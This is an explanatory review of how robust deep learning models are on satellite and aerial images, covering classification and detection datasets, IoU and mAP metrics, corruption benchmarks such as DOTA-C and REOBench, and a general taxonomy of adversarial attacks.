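# Robustness of deep learning for satellite and aerial images: corruptions and adversarial attacks on classification and detection

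## What do these networks do, and what can go wrong with their images?

Remote sensing is the observation of the Earth's surface from a distance, mostly with instruments on satellites, aircraft and drones. These instruments produce far more images than people can look through, so analysts leave much of the initial analysis to deep neural networks. These are programs with millions of internal numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts using examples that people have labeled. Networks that score well on clean test images score worse when noise, blur or cloud degrades the image, and an attacker can sometimes mislead them with a change too faint for a human analyst to notice. Robustness is the degree to which a network keeps its performance when an image changes in ways that should not change the answer.

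In this literature, "aerial" often includes satellite images. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for any overhead image taken with the camera pointing roughly straight down.

### Two tasks and three datasets

Scene classification assigns one label, such as airport or forest, to a whole overhead image. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Huang and Hu, 2026) lists monitoring land-use change among the uses of scene classification. For example, a planning office can run a classifier over the same district every year to see where farmland has turned industrial. Object detection draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. In maritime surveillance, a coast guard can compare the ships a detector finds with those that have reported their positions by radio. A detector may return hundreds of results per image, and it can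 make more kinds of error than a classifier. It can miss a ship, report one that does not exist, confuse a ship with a pier or put the box in the wrong place.

Much of the evidence on classifiers comes from AID, the Aerial Image Dataset. In *AID* (2016), Xia, Hu and colleagues collected 10,000 images of 600 by 600 pixels from Google Earth, which specialists sorted into 30 scene classes. A pixel covers from half a meter to about eight meters of ground. The team chose images from many countries and seasons and deliberately included classes that look alike. The best networks they tried labeled 89.6% of test images correctly after training on half the dataset, and 86.9% after training on a fifth of it. Schools were the hardest class, with 49% labeled correctly, and the networks often labeled resorts as parks. *Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022) notes that AID has no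 official division into training and test images. Each study makes its own, so the accuracies in two papers can differ by a few points for that reason alone.

The main dataset for detection is DOTA (Xia, Bai and colleagues, 2017), whose first version has 2,806 images with 188,282 objects in 15 classes, including planes, ships, bridges, storage tanks, and small and large vehicles. Its boxes rotate with the object because upright boxes fit diagonal objects poorly. A ship 40 pixels long and 10 wide fills a rotated box of 400 square pixels. If the ship lies diagonally, the smallest upright box around it covers 1,250 square pixels, and more than two thirds of that is water or the neighboring ship. Version 1.5 added objects under 10 pixels and more than doubled the object count on the same images. Version 2.0 has 18 classes and about 1.8 million objects, so a "DOTA score" can refer to any of three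 rather different tests.

*Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2019) introduced DIOR, which has 23,463 images and 192,472 objects in 20 classes, marked with upright boxes. A variant, DIOR-R, has the same images with rotated boxes (*RingMoE*, 2025). DIOR's images were chosen to vary in weather, season and quality, so its "clean" test images are not all pristine. Far larger collections now exist. *LEVIRDet* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 2.56 million boxes in 159 categories, partly by correcting and extending the labels of older datasets, including DOTA and DIOR.

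### How a prediction counts as right or wrong

The usual score for scene classification is accuracy, the fraction of test images that the network labels correctly. Detection needs a more complicated score because a predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures the fit. It is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover together:

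IoU = area of overlap / area of union

If a detector draws a box of the right size and angle for the earlier ship of 40 by 10 pixels, but places it 10 pixels too far forward, the overlap is 30 × 10 = 300, the union is 400 + 400 − 300 = 500, and the IoU is 0.6. A common rule accepts any box with the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5, so this detection counts as correct. If the box is only 5 pixels off, but sideways, the overlap falls to 200, the union grows to 600, and the IoU is 0.33. Under the same rule, the detector has now missed a ship and raised a false alarm. For a bridge of 400 by 100 pixels, the same sideways error leaves the IoU at 0.90.

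Each detection also comes with a confidence score, and the user sets the threshold that a score must reach for the detection to count. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose an image contains four ships, and the detector returns five boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is 1 until the detector has found half the ships. At the third ship, three of four boxes are right, so precision is 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth ship, so the AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

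Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all object classes, so a rare class weighs as much as a common one. In the first version of DOTA, the 822 helicopters count for as much as the 48,891 small vehicles.

Papers also differ in the IoU they require. AP50 accepts boxes at 0.5, while mAP50-95 averages the results over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher. *RiO-DETRv2* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an mAP50-95 of 54.1 on the first version of DOTA for its largest model. Its medium-sized model scores 53.2 by that measure and 80.8 by AP50. The best rotated-box detector in the original DOTA paper, nine years earlier, also scored 54.1, but by AP50.

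### The families of networks

A convolutional network passes small learned filters over the image in successive layers, which combine edges and textures into larger shapes. A transformer cuts the image into patches and computes each patch's features from all the others, an operation called attention. Either can serve as the backbone, the part that turns an image into features for the classifier or detector.

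A one-stage detector predicts boxes and classes in a single pass over the backbone's features. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that may contain an object, then refines and labels them. *GSDet* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also describes newer transformer detectors, which start from a fixed number of learned "queries" and turn each one into either a final box or a "no object" result.

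Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. One pretraining method, masked image reconstruction, hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in, which requires no labels. Another, image-text matching, uses captioned images and trains the network to give each image and its caption similar internal representations, so that a user can later specify a class in words. Yang and colleagues caution that detectors prompted with text remain sensitive to small objects and to the wording of the prompt.

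### What sets overhead images apart

Most of these designs were first developed for ordinary photographs. In *Mission Critical*, Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) argue that satellite data differ enough from photographs to need their own methods. Several of the differences matter for robustness.

Objects in satellite and aerial images are small, so a blur a few pixels wide, which would barely affect a portrait, can erase a car. In version 2.0 of the aerial image dataset DOTA, 77% of objects are between 10 and 50 pixels high, compared with 14% in PASCAL VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs. In the LEVIRDet collection, 62% measure less than 32 pixels across. A car 4.5 meters long is 15 pixels long at 0.3 meters per pixel, the resolution of the WorldView-3 satellite, and less than half a pixel long at 10 meters per pixel.

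The wide range of sizes also makes mapping difficult. Targets range from single trees to forests many kilometers wide, and within DOTA a vehicle may measure 30 pixels and a bridge 1,200. Most things in street photographs are upright, but a truck in an overhead image can point in any direction. Standard convolutional layers respond to a shape in the same way wherever it is in the image, but not when it is rotated, so the network has to learn rotations from its training examples. Rolf and colleagues cite a small network designed to handle rotation that mapped land cover better than a larger conventional one.

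Weather can also degrade optical images. The sensors record reflected sunlight, so haze washes out the ground and thick cloud hides it. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud because it emits its own microwaves and forms an image from their reflections.

Overhead images can also exceed 20,000 pixels on a side, which is too large for a graphics processor's memory, and shrinking them would destroy the small objects. Practitioners therefore cut each image into tiles, typically 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with an overlap of about 200, run the detector on each tile, map the boxes back to the full image and delete duplicates. A cut can split an object such as an airplane, but objects in the overlap appear in two tiles at different positions. This gives the system a second chance to detect them and presumably makes attacks harder.

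Nearly all of a typical satellite scene is background. Ding and colleagues (2021) found that objects fill 0.3% of the pixels in DOTA's images from the Chinese satellites Gaofen-2 and Jilin-1, and 3.7% in its Google Earth images, for which the collectors chose places with many objects. A detector that raises few false alarms on DOTA may raise many more over open country.

Many sensors record more than red, green and blue. The Sentinel-2 satellites capture 13 spectral bands, including near-infrared and shortwave infrared, at 12 bits of precision, compared with 8 for an ordinary photograph. AID and DOTA contain only color or gray images, so results on them may not apply to networks that rely on infrared.

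### Three sources of failure

A corruption is an image degradation, such as noise, blur, haze or cloud, that is not designed to mislead the network. A distribution shift is a difference between the training images and the images the network is later used on, such as a new region, season or sensor. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image computed to make a network err.

For a detector that finds boats in harbors, haze is a corruption. A sharp image of a harbor in another country, where the boats have different shapes, is a distribution shift. A faint pattern of pixel changes that makes the detector miss the boats is an adversarial perturbation. These categories can overlap. Snow, for example, is both bad weather and a new season for a network trained only on summer images. Researchers mostly separate the categories by how they produce the test images. They degrade clean images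 in software to study corruption, gather images from elsewhere to study shift, and run an optimization against a network to study attacks.

The effect of dataset shift is easy to overestimate when the new images are also harder. In the DOTA paper, Xia and colleagues trained a detector on UCAS-AOD, a smaller dataset of planes and vehicles. Its mAP was 89.4 on UCAS-AOD and 53.6 on DOTA. The same type of detector trained on DOTA reached only 60.5 on the same DOTA images, so about 7 points of the 36-point gap came from the mismatch in training and the rest from harder images. In the opposite direction, training on DOTA and testing on UCAS-AOD, the mismatch lowered mAP by about 13 points.

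Broader training data seem to have reduced this problem since 2017. The LEVIRDet detector of Yang and colleagues averaged 80.6 across nine outside benchmarks without training on any of them, while the strongest competitor, which did train on each benchmark, averaged 75.5. Three of the benchmarks share image sources with the LEVIRDet training set, though no test images, so the test was slightly easier for LEVIRDet than it first appears.

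Robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks require different evidence. Haze is not aimed at a network's weak points, so average performance over many hazy images is a fair summary of its effect. An attacker searches for those weak points, so a network can perform well on average under random noise and still fail against a much fainter, optimized change. A good score on a corruption benchmark is therefore weak evidence of safety from attack.

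### An attack between the ground and the network

The terms used for attacks are easiest to understand by following a single image from the scene to the network. Sunlight reflects off a ship in the harbor, passes through the air and enters a satellite's sensor, which converts it into numbers. A ground station stores the file. Software cuts the image into tiles and passes each to the network, which returns a label or a list of boxes.

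Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, classify attacks by where on this path they occur. A physical attack alters the scene or the imaging process before the sensor takes the image, for example with a printed pattern on the ship's deck. A digital attack edits the pixel values afterwards, which gives the attacker precise control over every pixel but requires access to the data. A physical attacker needs access only to the ship, but the pattern has to work through the atmosphere, at the sensor's resolution and in whatever light there is. A camera cannot pick up faint perturbations that cover a whole image, so physical attacks often use an adversarial patch, a visible, localized pattern that an attacker can optimize on a computer and then print.

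Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have full access to the target network, including its parameters and its gradients, which show how the output would shift if a given pixel changed. In a black-box attack, they lack the parameters. They can compute the attack on a surrogate model, a network they do have, and rely on transferability, the tendency of an attack on one network to mislead another. Or they can send the target many queries and estimate its gradients from the outputs. Mei and colleagues add a gray-box category for partial knowledge. White-box attacks are a harder test of a network, but black-box attacks are usually closer to what an outsider could do.

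Finally, attacks differ in their goal. Suppose a scene classifier f gives the harbor tile x its correct label y, "port", so that f(x) = y. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to get a new image, x* = x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, f(x*) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x*) equals a label the attacker chose beforehand, say "farmland". To keep a digital perturbation inconspicuous, researchers cap its size, as measured by a norm. Capping the L∞ norm, a common choice, limits the change at each pixel to at most ε, for instance 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Against a detector, the attacker may want to hide the ship, cause a false detection where there is no ship, or have the ship labeled as something else.

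An attacker can combine these choices. For example, they might compute a patch with full access to a detector on their own computer, print it, lay it on the deck, and rely on transferability to mislead a detector they have never seen.

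## How is robustness to image corruption measured?

Researchers usually train a network on clean images, degrade copies of the test images in software at several strengths, and compare the network's scores on the clean and degraded copies. To test a ship detector against haze, for example, they add the haze in software because no satellite can photograph the same harbor at the same moment with and without it. The added haze does not move the ships, so the original labels stay correct and only the image quality changes.

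### The recipe from ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark for measuring robustness on everyday photographs. It applies 15 types of corruption to test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

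Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because they wanted the benchmark to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. Training on one kind of blur helps a network handle that blur, but studies they cite found that the benefit does not carry over to other kinds. For developers who need corrupted images while tuning a network, they supplied four extra types, one per group.

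Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) extended the method to detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They adapted the corruption software to images of any size, which overhead images require, and introduced two summary scores, mPC and rPC, that researchers later used for aerial detectors.

### Benchmarks for overhead images

In 2023, Mei and colleagues built AID-NN and DOTA-NN by applying seven corruptions, at five levels each, to the AID and DOTA datasets. Four are pixel noise (Gaussian, Poisson, salt-and-pepper and "random"), and the other three are rain, snow and fog. Blur is not included. They split AID in half for training and testing, so each classifier was tested on 5,000 images, each in 35 degraded versions. They tested 23 classifiers and 20 detectors, and scored them with ordinary accuracy and mAP.

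*On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) follows ImageNet-C more closely. Its DOTA-C benchmark applies 19 corruptions at five severity levels to the 937 test images of DOTA's first version, which makes about 89,000 degraded images. The 19 types are the original 15 plus the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich had set aside for tuning. A model tuned on those four, as the original rules allow, would therefore be tested on them again in DOTA-C. The four are also somewhat milder than the rest. Without them, the average score of RoI Transformer, one of the detectors tested, would fall from 39.9 to 38.3.

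Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *REOBench*, turned to foundation models and widened the range of tasks to six. Scene classification uses AID, and detection uses DIOR with rotated boxes. A third task is segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. In the remaining three, a model writes a caption, answers a question about an image, or finds an object from a description. The benchmark has 12 corruptions at five levels, in three groups:

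- Environmental: cloud, haze, and changes in brightness and contrast.
- Sensor: Gaussian blur, motion blur, Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, compression artifacts, and data gaps, which are missing stripes like those in images from the Landsat 7 satellite after a fault.
- Geometric: rotation, scaling and translation.

The geometric corruptions move the ships, so for detection REOBench supplies new boxes to match the rotated, scaled or shifted images. It leaves these corruptions out of the three language tasks, where a rotation could make a correct description such as "the ship in the upper left" wrong.

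REOBench defines its severity levels with specific published settings. Haze blends the image with white, at 20% in level 1 and 60% in level 5. Over the same levels, JPEG quality falls from 30 to 10 and rotation grows from 30 to 90 degrees. Level 1 of the brightness and contrast corruption adds nothing to the brightness and multiplies the contrast by 1.0, which appears to leave the image unchanged. If so, a fifth of that corruption's score comes from clean images.

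Two newer benchmarks depart further from ImageNet-C. Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026), in *RSPDBench*, object that REOBench's severity levels have no link to the specifications of real sensors. They base their own benchmark's three levels on the Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 satellites. For example, the mild brightness error is 3%, the maximum Landsat 8's calibration requirement allows, and the severe one is 15%. The other single defects are lost resolution, noise and misalignment between spectral bands.

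RSPDBench also has two chains of combined defects. One of these chains changes the brightness, blurs the image and adds noise. In some cases, a chain lowered a model's score by up to 38 percentage points more than its worst single component did. Tests that apply one corruption at a time cannot detect these additional losses.

*ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RS-OVSS-C, a benchmark for segmentation models that take class names as text. It covers eight datasets and includes two corruptions that the older benchmarks lack: a shadow over part of the image, and periodic bright and dark bands.

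| Benchmark | Task | Corruptions | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID-NN | Scene classification | 7 | 5 |
| DOTA-NN | Detection | 7 | 5 |
| DOTA-C | Detection | 19 | 5 |
| DOTA-Cloudy | Detection | Cloud only | Not graded |
| REOBench | Six tasks | 12 (9 for language tasks) | 5 |
| RSPDBench | Classification, segmentation | 4 single, 2 chains | 3 |
| RS-OVSS-C | Segmentation | 6 | 1 |

### How DOTA-Cloudy adds a cloud

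ImageNet-C has fog but no clouds seen from above, so He and colleagues built a second benchmark, DOTA-Cloudy, for clouds alone. They judged that clouds made by generative networks often have unnatural shapes, so they used real ones instead. They cut 30 cloudy images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from 10 Landsat 8 scenes, then transferred the clouds in three steps.

The first separates cloud from ground by brightness. The software subtracts a threshold Γ from every pixel and sets negative results to zero:

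thinned cloud = max(0, cloudy image − Γ)

Three pixels showing dark ground, thin cloud and thick cloud might have brightness values of 90, 160 and 220 out of 255. Subtracting a threshold of 100 and setting negative values to 0 changes them to 0, 60 and 120. This removes the ground but makes the clouds too dark.

The second step restores their brightness. The software multiplies the thinned cloud by a factor k:

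k = original total brightness of the cloud pixels / their total after subtraction

Here k is (160 + 220) / (60 + 120), or about 2.1, and the three pixels become 0, 127 and 253. This restores the total to 380, but the thin cloud is fainter than it was and the thick cloud is brighter.

The third step blends this cloud layer into a clear image. The denser the cloud, the less of the ground shows through:

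result = clear image × (1 − cloud layer / 255) + 0.95 × cloud layer

The factor 0.95 stands for atmospheric light. If the clear image has a brightness of 80 at all three places, the results are 80, 161 and 241. The first pixel is unchanged, the second is a mixture, and the third is almost pure cloud. (The formula in the paper lacks the division by 255. Taken literally, it would give the first pixel a brightness of 20,400, so this is presumably a slip in notation.)

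The brightness threshold in the method's first step cannot distinguish cloud from snow or pale sand. The method also has no natural way to grade the clouds from 1 to 5, so He and colleagues report a single AP50 on the cloudy images and its ratio to the AP50 on clean ones.

### Three scores and the rankings they give

A benchmark like DOTA-C yields 95 results per detector, one for each corruption and level. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is their average. If P(c, s) is the accuracy or mAP under corruption c at severity level s, and there are C corruptions and S levels, then

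mPC = (1 / (C × S)) × Σ P(c, s)

where the sum runs over every corruption and level. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of clean performance that survives:

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

REOBench instead uses the performance drop. For a classifier f, an image x with correct label y, and a corruption c, the definition is

ΔTP = Pr[f(x) = y] − E[Pr[f(c(x)) = y]]

where Pr is the probability of a correct answer and E is the average over corruptions. In practice this is clean accuracy minus average accuracy under corruption, in percentage points. For detection, mAP takes the place of accuracy. RSPDBench uses the drop as a percentage of the clean score, which is the same as 100% minus rPC.

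These measures are all calculated from the same two numbers, but they can rank models differently. The table compares three detectors on DOTA-C and two classifiers on REOBench. GeoRSCLIP was trained to match images with captions, and ViT-L is the larger of its two backbones. GeoChat adds a large language model and answers in text.

| Model | Clean | Under corruption | Points lost | Share kept (rPC) |
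|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoI Transformer | 76.1 | 39.9 | 36.2 | 52.5% |
| Oriented R-CNN | 75.7 | 40.7 | 35.0 | 53.7% |
| Rotated RetinaNet | 68.4 | 37.3 | 31.1 | 54.6% |
| GeoChat | 65.85 | 61.72 | 4.13 | 93.7% |
| GeoRSCLIP ViT-L | 97.40 | 91.80 | 5.59 | 94.3% |

RoI Transformer scores higher than Oriented R-CNN on clean images but lower on corrupted ones. It also scores lower on DOTA-Cloudy, at 60.0 against 60.6. These gaps are under a point, and another training run might well reverse them. The rankings differ more clearly for Rotated RetinaNet, which has the lowest mPC of the eleven detectors that He and colleagues tested but the second-highest rPC. It keeps a large share of its clean-image performance, but that performance was lower to begin with, so Oriented R-CNN would still be the better choice for corrupted images.

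The ranking of the two classifiers also depends on the measure. GeoChat loses 4.13 points of accuracy and GeoRSCLIP loses 5.59, so GeoChat looks more robust by REOBench's score. GeoRSCLIP looks more robust when the loss is divided by clean accuracy, at 5.7% against 6.3% for GeoChat. GeoChat looks more robust again when errors are counted, because its error rate rises from 34.2% to 38.3% while GeoRSCLIP's more than triples, from 2.6% to 8.2%. GeoRSCLIP's accuracy on corrupted images is still 30 points higher. The comparison is uneven, because GeoRSCLIP had a final layer trained on AID and GeoChat had no training for the test.

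ImageNet-C's own scores are based on errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's errors over the five levels of a corruption and divide the total by that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. This keeps hard corruptions such as fog from dominating the average. A second version first subtracts each network's errors on clean images. The newer ResNet-50 network makes about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet by the first score, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress in robustness between the two generations of networks when they used the second.

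A small drop can also mean that a model hardly uses the image, since a program that ignored the image and always gave the same answers would have a drop of zero. In REOBench's question-answering task, the model LHRS-Bot scored 35.72% both on clean images and under seven of the nine corruptions. Its drop was the smallest in that test, at under 0.2 points.

mPC is the most direct guide for choosing a network to use on poor images, and Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by it. They also ask for clean performance and rPC, because a detector's mPC can improve either because it resists corruption better or because it performs better overall. Readers can calculate both the drop and rPC from clean performance and mPC.

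Even mPC depends on a choice of weights. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world. The benchmarks weight all corruptions equally because nobody has those frequencies. A coast guard that sees haze every week but almost never sees salt-and-pepper noise would do better to use the haze results than the average.

### Why scores from different benchmarks do not compare

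REOBench's detection test uses the Oriented R-CNN design with a foundation model as its backbone. With GeoRSCLIP ViT-L as the backbone, the detector scores 69.8 on clean images and 63.4 under corruption, so it keeps 91% of its performance. The standard Oriented R-CNN keeps 54% on DOTA-C. The two tests also differ in almost every other way, so the gap may not be due to the foundation model.

The benchmarks average over different mixes of corruptions. Pixel noise accounts for four of the seven types in DOTA-NN, four of 19 in DOTA-C and two of 12 in REOBench. The mix can greatly affect a detector's score. Five of DOTA-C's types have close counterparts in DOTA-NN: Gaussian noise, shot noise (another name for Poisson noise), impulse noise (a color version of salt-and-pepper), snow and fog. If DOTA-C averaged over only these five, RoI Transformer would score 26.7 instead of 39.9. The mix can also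 affect rankings. Faruk and colleagues found that the ranking of models under lost resolution was largely the reverse of their ranking under brightness errors.

Benchmarks define severity levels differently. RSPDBench's severe noise has a standard deviation of 5% of the average brightness. In an image whose average is 40% of the full range, that is 0.02 of the range. REOBench's mildest Gaussian noise is 0.04, apparently on the same scale, which would make it twice as strong. The same setting can also vary in strength within one benchmark. REOBench's largest shift, 35 pixels, is 14% of the width of its 256-pixel AID images but 4% of the width of its 800-pixel DIOR images. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) also notes that degradations of equal nominal strength may affect models differently.

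Measured robustness depends on the underlying images, even when the corruptions are identical. Michaelis and colleagues tested the same type of detector, Faster R-CNN, on three datasets with the same 15 corruptions. It kept 60% of its performance on the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC, 50% on those of COCO, and 33% on the street scenes of Cityscapes, which contain many small objects. Part of the gap between PASCAL VOC and COCO may come from the scoring, since they used AP50 for PASCAL VOC and the stricter average over IoU thresholds for the other two, but this difference can't explain the drop from COCO to Cityscapes.

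Differences in procedure are easier to miss. For example, the REOBench team trains on four-fifths of AID, while Mei and colleagues train on half. DOTA-NN and DOTA-C both use DOTA, but Mei and colleagues cut the images into tiles before adding noise, while He and colleagues corrupt the whole image before cutting it. The order should matter little for noise that treats each pixel separately, but it matters a great deal for zoom blur, which smears an image outward from its center. A zoom of 10% moves a point at the edge of a 4,000-pixel image by 200 pixels, but a point at the edge of a 1,024-pixel tile by only 51.

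## Which corruptions do the most damage?

For object detectors, noise that affects every pixel usually does the most damage, followed by blur. Haze, patchy cloud and extra brightness do less. For scene classifiers, the worst corruption is motion blur in one benchmark and noise in another, which did not test blur. The ranking of corruptions varies less between benchmarks than the size of the losses. For example, Gaussian noise lowers one type of detector's average precision by 54 points on DOTA-C but only 7 on REOBench.

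### Detection results on DOTA-C

He et al. tested eleven detectors on DOTA-C's 19 corruptions. The table shows the share of their performance on clean images that the detectors kept, averaged over the five severity levels. The middle column gives the range across all eleven, and the right column gives results on individual corruptions for one of them, Oriented R-CNN.

| Category | Share kept, all detectors | Share kept, Oriented R-CNN |
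|---|---|---|
| Noise | 27–35% | Impulse 25%, Gaussian 29%, shot 29%, speckle 40% |
| Blur | 50–58% | Zoom 20%, defocus 55%, motion 56%, Gaussian 59%, glass 65% |
| Weather | 62–73% | Snow 34%, frost 64%, spatter 64%, fog 68%, brightness 87% |
| Digital | 64–69% | Elastic 46%, contrast 57%, JPEG 67%, pixelation 73%, saturation 84% |

All eleven detectors scored lowest under zoom blur and highest under added brightness. Zoom blur imitates a camera that zooms in while its shutter is open. Satellites hardly ever produce this effect, so the benchmark's worst result is also one of its least relevant in practice. If zoom blur is excluded, Oriented R-CNN keeps 59% of its performance under blur instead of 51%.

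Elastic distortion, which bends the image locally, may do less damage than measured, because it shifts objects slightly while the ground-truth boxes apparently stay where they were. For a small vehicle, a shift of a few pixels is enough to make a correct detection count as a miss.

The good result for brightness also needs care, because this corruption only makes images lighter. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) simulated low light in drone images of people in search-and-rescue scenes by darkening the images and adding sensor noise and a blue tint. On SARD, one of their two datasets, the detector Faster R-CNN found 88% of the people in clean images. It found 42% with a third of the light, 8% with an eighth, and nobody with about a twentieth, which they compare to a dim dusk. Two other detectors also found nobody at the darkest level, and the results were the same on the second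 dataset, HERIDAL. Vinaykumar and Kamasani have not yet tested whether the darkness, the noise or the tint is responsible.

Mei and colleagues also found that noise did more damage than weather to the detectors they tested on DOTA-NN. Random and salt-and-pepper noise were the most damaging, followed by Gaussian and Poisson noise, and then rain, snow and fog. Raising the severity level also had a larger effect for noise than for weather.

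Snow is nearly as harmful as noise on DOTA-C but among the milder corruptions on DOTA-NN. The simulated snow probably differs in strength between the two benchmarks. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* lists several detection benchmarks that changed the ImageNet-C corruptions or their settings, so corruptions with the same name can differ in strength.

The ranking of corruptions is partly different for everyday photographs. In *Continual Adaptation* (2025), a detector that scored 44.2 on clean photographs from the COCO dataset fell to 4.5 under glass blur and 4.6 under zoom blur, but only to 38.4 under fog. On the overhead images in DOTA-C, glass blur is the mildest of the five blurs, and fog reduces Oriented R-CNN's performance by almost a third. Although the detectors differ, these results are a reason not to assume that rankings from photographs hold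 for overhead images.

### How noise, blur and haze affect a network

A network's early layers find edges by comparing neighboring pixels, and noise creates false differences between them throughout the image. Suppose a car is brighter than the road by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. At severity level 3, the software released with ImageNet-C adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.18. The difference between two neighboring pixels of bare road then has a standard deviation of 0.18 × √2, or about 0.25, which is larger than the real difference of 0.2 between the car and the road.

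Averaging pixels can still reveal the car. Averaging over n pixels divides the noise by √n, so over the 90 pixels of a 15-by-6-pixel car, the noise falls to about 0.02, a tenth of the car's contrast. But a network trained on clean images probably hasn't learned to average this way. Its edge filters respond all over the noisy image, and the features reaching its later layers have a different mean and spread than in training. Accuracy should fall most for small objects, because they have few pixels to average.

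Blur creates no false edges, but it removes fine detail. If motion blur of length L crosses an object of width w, and L is larger than w, then roughly

remaining contrast = w / L

A 10-pixel blur across the width of a 6-pixel-wide car leaves the car with 60% of its contrast. The same blur across the 40-pixel-wide body of a large plane softens the outline but leaves full contrast in the middle. Near the edge of a large image, zoom blur can cause a 200-pixel smear, which would leave a 30-pixel vehicle with 15% of its contrast.

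The results of Vinaykumar and Kamasani fit this account. Their strongest motion blur is 100 pixels long on the large HERIDAL images and 16 on the smaller SARD images, although most people in both datasets cover a similar number of pixels. Under this blur, the three detectors found between 33% and 48% of the people in SARD and at most 0.3% in HERIDAL. With rain streaks, which also grow with image size, they found at least 78% in SARD and at most 6% in HERIDAL. The datasets differ in other ways, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani have not run the control test of scaling the blur to the size of the people. Still, a score under blur means little without the size of the objects in pixels.

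Uniform haze reduces contrast without moving edges or creating false ones. For example, haze that blends an image with 60% white shrinks every difference between pixels to 40% of its original size.

However, corruptions that reduce contrast by similar amounts can do very different damage. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated smoke and dust that left images with nearly the same overall contrast. At the strongest level on SARD, the detector YOLOv11 found 39% of the people through smoke and only 6% through dust. The simulated dust is brown and grainy, and its density varies across the image in a different pattern from the smoke's. The grain may act like noise, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test which of these differences matters.

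A corruption can also change how large objects appear. A network learns the usual size of a car or a ship from its training images, and a higher camera makes both look smaller. REOBench imitates this by scaling test images down to as little as half their size. Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on DIOR, and for seven of them scaling did the most damage of the twelve corruptions, lowering scores by 11 to 17 points. Gaussian blur lowered the same seven detectors' scores by 6 to 9 points. Shrinking an image also removes detail, so these results do not fully separate the effect of apparent size from that of lost detail. Moving the image sideways, which changes neither, lowered scores by less than 2 points.

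### Why cloud does less damage than noise

On DOTA-Cloudy, the eleven detectors kept between 79% and 86% of their performance on clean images, mainly because clouds cover only part of an image. He et al. found that detections in the clear areas were almost identical to those on the clean image. If clouds completely hide a fifth of the ships in a harbor and the detector finds the others as before, it loses about a fifth of its performance. Noise affects every ship, so there are no unaffected ships to keep the average up.

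The comparison with fog, which covers the whole image, supports the same conclusion. Oriented R-CNN kept 80% of its performance under cloud and 68% under fog. But thickness matters as well as extent, and the clouds in DOTA-Cloudy have no severity levels to match to the fog's. In REOBench's detection test, cloud and haze did about equal damage, with each model's two scores within 1.5 points of each other.

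A detector with a good average score can still perform poorly under the cloud itself. He et al. compared a detector's internal features with and without cloud. Under the cloud, the features responded less to objects and more to the background, which produced false alarms. In example images, cloud impaired the detection of large objects such as planes less than that of small vehicles, but He et al. did not measure the effect on each class. A cloud over the middle of a plane may leave the wings and tail visible, while a patch of the same size can cover a 15-pixel car entirely.

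Bright reflections can also cause false alarms. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani added strong sun glint to the SARD images, Faster R-CNN's false alarms rose from 33 to 655, and its precision fell from 97% to 51%. Under most of their other corruptions, the detectors mainly missed people, and the remaining boxes stayed roughly in the right place. These misses are hard to notice because an operator who sees no boxes cannot tell whether the area is empty or the detector has stopped working.

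### Scene classification and segmentation

On AID-NN, Mei and colleagues found that random noise lowered the classifiers' accuracy more than any of the other six corruptions did. As with the detectors, accuracy fell further at higher severity levels.

Results for the same dataset, AID, are different in REOBench, which includes blur. Motion blur lowered accuracy the most in 15 of the 16 tests that Li and colleagues ran on it. Accuracy fell from 97.40% to 71.03% for GeoRSCLIP ViT-L, and from 90.85% to 32.44% for SATLAS, a model pretrained on satellite images. The exception was SatMAE, a model pretrained by reconstructing hidden parts of images. Haze lowered its accuracy the most, from 72.05% to 28.31%.

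The published settings do not explain why motion blur was so damaging. The strongest motion blur is 10 pixels long and the widest Gaussian blur uses an 11-pixel window, yet Gaussian blur lowered GeoRSCLIP ViT-L's score by only 1.3 points. The small size of the AID images cannot be the reason, because it affects both blurs. In the detection and segmentation tests, which use the same settings, every model's scores under the two blurs were within 2 points of each other. The motion blur on AID may therefore have been stronger than the settings indicate, and the result needs replication.

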